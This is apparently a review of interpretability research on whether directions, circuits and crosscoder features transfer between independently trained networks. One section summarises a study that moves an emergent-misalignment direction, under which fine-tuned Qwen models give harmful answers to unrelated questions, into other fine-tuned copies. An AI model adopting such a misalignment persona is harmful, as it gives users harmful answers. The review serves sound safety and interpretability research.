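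### Swapping a count between two networks

Grant measured how a second network behaves when given an activation from the first. The method, Model Alignment Search, works like distributed alignment search but uses a separate rotation for each network. Grant mostly used GRUs, recurrent networks that update a single state (here a vector of 128 numbers) with each token. The networks receive between 1 and 20 items followed by a signal, and must then produce one response for each item and stop.

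To move the relevant part of A's state into B, the method computes

h_B′ = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Q_A and Q_B are the two rotations, each with its own scale factor. D keeps the first few rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If A has seen seven items and B has seen three, B should give seven responses after the swap. Grant trained the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each network. In the test on new swaps, a trial counted as correct only if the network got every predictable token right. The final score was the score for the worst direction.

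Using as few as four dimensions, the method could swap states between networks trained from different seeds about as well as distributed alignment search could within one network. It also failed where it should, so the rotations evidently can't make just any two networks appear to match. It scored poorly between GRUs and transformers, because the transformers recount the items at every step instead of keeping a running total. Transfer was also worse between networks trained on different tasks, such as giving the count modulo 4 or rounding it to a multiple of 3.

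This is a causal test between seeds, but it doesn't meet the definition of cross-seed causal transfer, because Grant fitted the maps on the same behaviour that the test measures. The swapped part, though small, also carries everything about A's state that matters for A's behaviour, rather than one of several variables that a researcher could change separately.

A variant of the method comes closer to the definition. Grant designed it for comparisons with brains, where researchers can often record activity but not change it. It treats one network like such a brain and fits the map to recorded states that have the right count, instead of to the network's responses after a swap. This variant moved states into that network better than the other methods Grant compared it with. But Grant tried several settings and reported the result from the training step that worked best in that direction, so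 the effect under test still influenced the choice of map.

### A direction shared through pretraining

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a direction between fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen2.5-32B. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones, then added it to a model that had not gone through the same fine-tuning.

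Across three seeds, with 800 responses each, this made 2.83 per cent of responses misaligned (about 68 of 2,400), compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. A direction for sentiment produced fewer misaligned responses than the random ones. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight test questions.

The seeds here affect only the fine-tuning. All the models began from the same pretrained weights, so their residual streams already shared coordinates, and Drake and Eberstadt didn't need a map between them. Directions estimated from separate fine-tuning runs had pairwise cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. A fourth run produced too few misaligned responses to estimate a direction, so the average includes only runs that clearly acquired the behaviour. The experiment shows that direct reuse can work after separate fine-tuning, but not whether it would work after separate pretraining.

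### Between models with different architectures

Different models usually differ in their random seeds along with everything else, so transfers between them are relevant too.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, moved a safety direction from language models to image and video generators. They estimated the direction in models such as Llama 3.1 from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe description of a similar scene. They then fitted a rotation, a linear map or a small neural network between the two models' activations, using only harmless prompts. They set the mapped vector's length from the typical size of activations in each model, so that it didn't depend on the map.

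Adding this vector reduced unsafe images about as much as a direction found in the image generator itself with unsafe examples. Poppi and colleagues fitted the map without using the effect they wanted to produce, which is the main requirement for cross-seed causal transfer. But they intervened in the text encoders that supply the generators' prompts, some of which are closely related to language models. Safety is also a broad property that affects many prompts, so a direction for it may be much easier to move than one for "Texas".

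Poppi and colleagues also cite earlier transfers between language models. Chen and colleagues used affine maps to move steering vectors, probes and SAEs, and Huang and colleagues used linear maps to move steering vectors.

Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without using labelled examples from the second model. The transferred probes for five properties, including toxicity and sentiment, scored between 0.67 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a control, Lee and Kondor replaced the second model with one that had random weights. Four of the five probes then scored below 0.6, which shows that most of the result depends on what the second model learned.

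Lee and Kondor built a more restricted map from a chosen set of properties. A full linear map could also transfer probes for properties outside that set. A probe for privacy violations scored 0.93 on Mistral with the full map and 0.68 with the restricted one. Lee and Kondor see the high score as a risk, because a user would have no warning if such a transfer failed. The score is mildly encouraging for the idea that networks share units, since neither map was fitted to privacy labels, but a probe can't show that the second model uses the property.

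### Which units have passed a causal test

Only Grant's small subspaces have passed a direct causal test between independently trained networks of the same kind, but the maps between those networks were trained on the intervention's effect itself. The broad safety directions have passed a stricter test of the map, but between different kinds of model. Whole attention heads and MLP layers did badly in McCann's bracket networks. None of these studies moved a single neuron, SAE latent or weight component into an independently trained network and checked whether it had the predicted effect.

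The nine Pythia networks would allow a much better test with little effort. A researcher could find a direction in one network that changes the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, and measure its effect on the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Unlike KL divergence, this difference shows whether "are" became more or less likely relative to "is". The researcher would then fit a rotation on text chosen for other purposes, apply the rotated direction to the other eight networks, and compute T for each.

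The same test should include as controls a random rotation, a free linear map and a rotated vector for an unrelated property. If the rotation worked nearly as well as each network's own direction and the controls did not, we would have good evidence that the direction recurs. If only the linear map worked, the researcher would still have to check whether the map had combined separate directions, as in the Dallas and Houston example.

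## Comparing the mechanisms of two networks

A researcher can work out the mechanism in each network separately and check whether the two match. Unlike moving an intervention from network A to network B, this does not require a map between their activations, but the researcher has to decide what counts as a match.

Outputs alone can't show whether two networks share a mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output can't distinguish them, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

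### Counting the parts that carry an answer

The same paper compares 30 trained GRUs, each with six hidden units. They learned to report the running parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string so far contains an odd number of ones. All 30 answer every string correctly. To find the units that carry the parity, the experimenters fed a network three bits, replaced the activations of some units with the values those units have after a different three-bit string, and then fed the network three more bits.

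Suppose the network reads 100, the replacement activations come from 110, and the remaining bits are 010. The normal output is 0, because 100010 contains two ones. A swap that transfers the parity should change the output to 1, because 110010 contains three. The experimenters tested swaps of every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits, and defined the circuit's size as the number of units in the smallest set whose swaps succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The circuit had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 networks and four in 1 network.

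Reordering the neurons doesn't change these counts, so we can compare them without matching neurons between networks. Whether the 30 networks compute alike depends on the unit of computation we choose, because they all hold the same causal variable, the parity so far, but store it in different numbers of neurons. The networks may be more similar than the counts suggest, because the experimenters swapped only whole neurons, and a single direction across several neurons might carry the parity in every network.

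The paper also tests language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Here the experimenters replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last token with their outputs on a sentence that repeats "Mary" instead. A swap succeeds if the model then prefers "John". They used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which a Stanford project had trained with one recipe and five network seeds. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences:

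| Model | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Heads needed at 0.90 | at 0.95 | at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All five seeds need two heads at a threshold of 0.90 and three at 0.98. They disagree at 0.95 because the success rates of their best pairs fall in a narrow range that includes 0.95. The number of heads needed can also change within a single training run. Between 200,000 and 400,000 training steps, the success rate of the best pair in seed 21 fell from 0.958 to 0.937, then rose to 0.963. At the 0.95 threshold, the circuit therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed at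 about 99 per cent.

GPT-2 small differs more clearly, since its best pair is far below all three thresholds. But OpenAI trained it with a different recipe, and it scales its attention scores differently, so it isn't a sixth seed of the same model.

Which heads are chosen is more informative than how many. In every seed, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. A head's index within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer isn't, so this is a modest sign that something recurs across seeds. But influential heads may tend to be in those layers anyway. In GPT-2 small, all 14 candidates are in layers 6 to 10.

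### How many interventions a claim costs

A measured success rate of 0.905 could easily belong to a set of heads whose true rate is below 0.90. *Same behavior, different mechanism* calculates how many interventions it takes to rule this out. If the chance of accepting a false claim must be at most α, the average number needed is at least

ln(1/α) / D

where D is the information that each intervention gives about whether the claim is false. For a set of heads with true success rate μ and a threshold τ,

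D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.90, a true rate μ of 0.975 requires at least 69 interventions, and a rate of 0.905 requires roughly 20,000. When the gap between μ and τ is small, halving it requires about four times as many interventions. Simulated tests that also had to find the right heads among 106 candidate sets needed a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343 to establish that two heads are enough.

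Researchers usually measure every set on a fixed batch of prompts and compare the best result with the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

To show that no smaller circuit exists, a researcher has to rule out every smaller set. For the larger models in the paper, ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. These searches established exact sizes in some cases. For example, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights need three, two and three heads respectively to recall capitals. But even when two networks need the same number of heads, they may use them for different things.

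### Different circuits in one network

A difference between circuits may also come from the search that found them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by repeating a search within single networks. The networks had to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, so that A B C D … A B C continues with D. The researchers made four sets of prompts from words of different frequency, ranging from rare to common, and a control set that mixed all four. In each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per set.

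Makou and colleagues found circuits with ACDC, a search method that starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP layers and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for words of different frequency had an average overlap of 0.37, and two circuits for words of the same frequency had an overlap of 0.39. Low overlap between a circuit for rare words and one for common words is therefore little evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

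Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences matter. They started with the connections that appeared for all five sets of prompts, and added those that appeared for only one set. If the added connections were specialised, they should mostly improve accuracy on the set they came from. In Pythia 1.4B, they improved accuracy on the other sets 97 per cent as much as on their own, and the lowest figure for any model was 81 per cent. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

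A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same procedure detected that the transformers used different mechanisms for the two tasks.

This result concerns circuits within one network, which all use the same weights, so it doesn't show that two networks with different circuits compute alike. It does provide a baseline, because we have to know how much the circuits from two searches on network A overlap before we treat an overlap of 0.37 between the circuits of A and B as a difference in mechanism.

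The GPT-2 experiment avoids this problem because it tested all 10,296 possible pairs of heads instead of relying on a search to choose them. In each of the five seeds, exactly one pair has a success rate above 0.90. This is compatible with the Pythia results because the two experiments use units of different sizes. A swap replaces a head's entire output, whereas ACDC chooses individual connections. A network can therefore have only one pair of heads that carries an answer, but many interchangeable sets of connections around that pair.

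The size of the unit can make a large difference. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components ACDC had selected, rather than only the connections it had selected, a circuit's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore both look complete at the level of components even if one lacks important connections.

### Different kinds of heads in three models

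Comparing kinds of heads allows for a coarser match, since two models could use the same kind in different layers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu grouped heads by what they attend to:

- previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one
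- induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it
- name-mover heads attend to the name that should come next
- S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, which the model should avoid.

Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured the change in accuracy on the task with two names, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
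|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 88% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 59% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different kind of head matters most in each model, but the ranking depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly affected accuracy but reduced the margin between the right name and the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. The ranking can also understate the importance of heads that compensate for each other. Removing the name-mover heads from Pythia improved its accuracy. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then scored the wrong name slightly above the right one.

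These models differ in architecture or training data as well as seed, and Xu studied only one training run of each, so two Pythia models trained from different seeds might be much more alike. Xu's measurements may also be unreliable. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57 per cent of prompts, but *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports 99.6 per cent with very similar sentences. Differences in wording seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

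These three studies therefore don't show whether networks with the same behaviour generally compute alike. Five seeds of GPT-2 use similar numbers of heads in similar layers, and networks whose training differs more also differ more in which heads matter. With a shared unit, we could check whether the layer 8 heads in two seeds do the same job by mapping the output that one of them writes for "John" into the other network and seeing whether it has the same effect there.

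### Comparing algorithms without naming their parts

The score that Sun and Toneva propose for comparing interpretations doesn't require us to choose a unit. It depends on how often two variants of one network are closer to each other than one of them is to a variant of the other network. Each round makes this check once for A and once for B, with new variants. If variants of the same network are closer in s checks over n rounds, the score is

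1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds involve 20 checks. If variants of the same network are closer in 10 of them, A and B are indistinguishable and the score is 1. If they are closer in 14, the score is 0.6, and if they are closer in all 20, it is 0. The distance between two networks is the error in predicting each one's activations from the other's with a linear map. Rotating or stretching a network's activations should therefore change the distance little, which is an advantage over comparing individual directions.

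Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights, using 10 variants of each and the task with two names. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had likewise found that each family consistently uses one circuit, and that the two families' circuits differ. Sun and Toneva infer that someone could study Pythia 160M to understand how Pythia 2.8B does the task.

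The two families also differ in training data and how they split text into tokens. Either difference could make their activations harder to predict from each other even if they used the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva can't explain why some pairs from different families, such as Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium, had unexpectedly high scores. A good test would be to compare OpenAI's GPT-2 small with the five Stanford seeds, because all six split text in the same way and we know how many heads each needs.

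Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on the distance between two interpretations. A large difference in representations implies a large difference in interpretation, after subtracting some error terms. One of these terms measures how far the activations in each layer and the final output are from being linear functions of each other. The bound is useless when this term is large, which is likely in the layers where intermediate steps happen. In the Dallas example, the residual stream contains "Texas" before it contains "Austin", so the logits won't yet be a linear function of it.

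A perfect score would justify using one network's explanation for the other, but it wouldn't show which activation to change in the larger model to get a particular result, so a shared unit would still be useful. Makou and colleagues' results also suggest that the score could depend on which circuit the researcher uses to make the variants.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps the units and learns them for both networks together. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations h_A and h_B of two networks on the same text and reconstructs both from one list of latents:

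z = σ(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B

Each latent has one activation but two directions, one in each network. The two residual streams can therefore have different orientations, and the researcher doesn't need to fit a rotation first. Researchers mostly use crosscoders for model diffing, which means looking for what differs between two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. The usual measure is the relative length of a latent's directions:

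r = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

If r is about 0.5, both networks use the latent about equally. If r is near 1, the latent seems to exist only in B.

But r can be near 1 because of how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) attributes some apparently new latents in chat models to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a latent with an activation of 1 should have a direction of length 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. An L1 penalty with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss for each unit of length. The total loss is then lowest at lengths 0 and 0.75, so r increases from 0.83 to 1 and a shared latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The paper replaces this penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length.

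Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A latent used by only one network helps with one reconstruction instead of two, so exclusive latents tend to combine several meanings, according to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal. Its solution is to set aside some latents as shared and penalise them less. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate sets of latents for each network and for what they share. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a latent only in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one only in Llama that controls claims of American exceptionalism.

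Finding the same exclusive latent repeatedly doesn't show that it matters. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Latents with a high relative length reappeared in crosscoders trained with different seeds. But when Fujisawa and Kondo removed these latents on 100 problems, they couldn't distinguish the effect on the task from that of a random change of the same size.

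They also ran two controls that compared the base model with itself. When both copies received the same text, none of 12 crosscoders had any exclusive latents. When each copy received a different half of the text, the crosscoders had 50 to 200 times as many exclusive latents as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and these were about as stable across seeds. Stable exclusive latents can therefore reflect a difference in the data even when the networks are identical.

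Small effects could also easily have gone unnoticed. If removing a latent spoiled five answers out of 100 that the random change left intact, and had no other effect, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Other crosscoder studies do report causal effects. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) found a small set of latents that mediate Qwen2.5-3B's ability to call software tools after reinforcement learning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) confirmed the causal effects of its latents by steering with them, and it found no such latents in a control where the two models didn't differ. One possible explanation is that learning to call tools adds a new output format that a few latents can control, while training on mathematics makes small adjustments to skills the base model already has.

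Crosscoders would be well suited to comparing two networks, A and B, trained from different seeds. For each shared latent, a crosscoder learns a direction in A and a mapped version of it in B, without using the effect of any intervention. A researcher could add each direction to the activations of its own network and compare the effects on the logits. A separate search in B would provide the native effect that T requires. A latent would fail this test if it fired on the same text in both networks but its two directions had different effects.

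### What a working definition would allow

The most practical use of a shared unit is to reuse an explanation after retraining. If a company has worked out how its model answers questions about capitals and then trains a new version from another seed, it would want to map the "Texas" unit into the new model instead of starting again. The mapped explanation should pass a test with predictions written down in advance, including some that an intervention will have no effect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* shows that such a test is feasible. Before running its experiments, it recorded 224 claims about circuits in seven language models and estimated the resources needed to test each. It tested 223 and confirmed 220, and the resources used were within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the confirmed claims. Those claims came from searching the same model they were tested on, but a researcher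 could also derive claims about network B from an explanation of network A. For this to be worthwhile, T would have to be close to 1, and testing the mapped explanation would have to take fewer resources than finding a new one.

A definition would also let researchers follow a mechanism through training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to copies of a model saved during training and found that most features begin to form around a particular point, while more complex ones appear later. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI should be able to predict such developments, intervene in them and eventually design them. It cites work by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed the same during training even though the parts that carried them out changed.

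A unit that can be tracked must therefore remain identifiable when different attention heads implement it, and it shouldn't appear to change just because a success rate crosses a threshold, as happened in seed 21. A good test is to check whether an intervention found early in training still works on later checkpoints. A stronger test is to suppress the unit when it first appears and check whether this delays the behaviour by as much as the explanation predicts.

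A third use is to distinguish a changed mechanism from a changed coordinate system, such as the rotation of the residual stream described in *Features of SAEs are universal*. To trust a method for this, we would need to test it on networks where we know the answer. We can apply a random symmetry to a network's weights, which changes only the coordinates, and the method should find no change in mechanism. It should find a difference in mechanism between Ramakrishnan's networks f and g, which have equal outputs but respond differently to interventions on their neurons. Both tests are needed because a method that always gives the same result would pass one of them.

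Finally, a definition would let us count a task's solutions. The 30 parity networks have three solutions if we count the units they need at a threshold of 0.90, but perhaps only one if we count causal variables. A count is meaningful only if small changes to the threshold don't alter it, and if networks that match a third network also match each other. A cut-off on T could easily fail the second condition. If interventions transfer from network A to B and from B to C with a T of 0.85 each, T from A to C might be only about 0.72, so a cut-off of 0.8 would match B with both A and C but not A with C.

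A comparison can also miss rare solutions if it includes too few training runs. Thirty runs have a 96 per cent chance of including a solution that arises in 10 per cent of runs, but only a 45 per cent chance of including one that arises in 2 per cent. The parity circuit with four units appeared once in 30 runs, so its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 per cent, and there may be rarer solutions that have not yet been seen.
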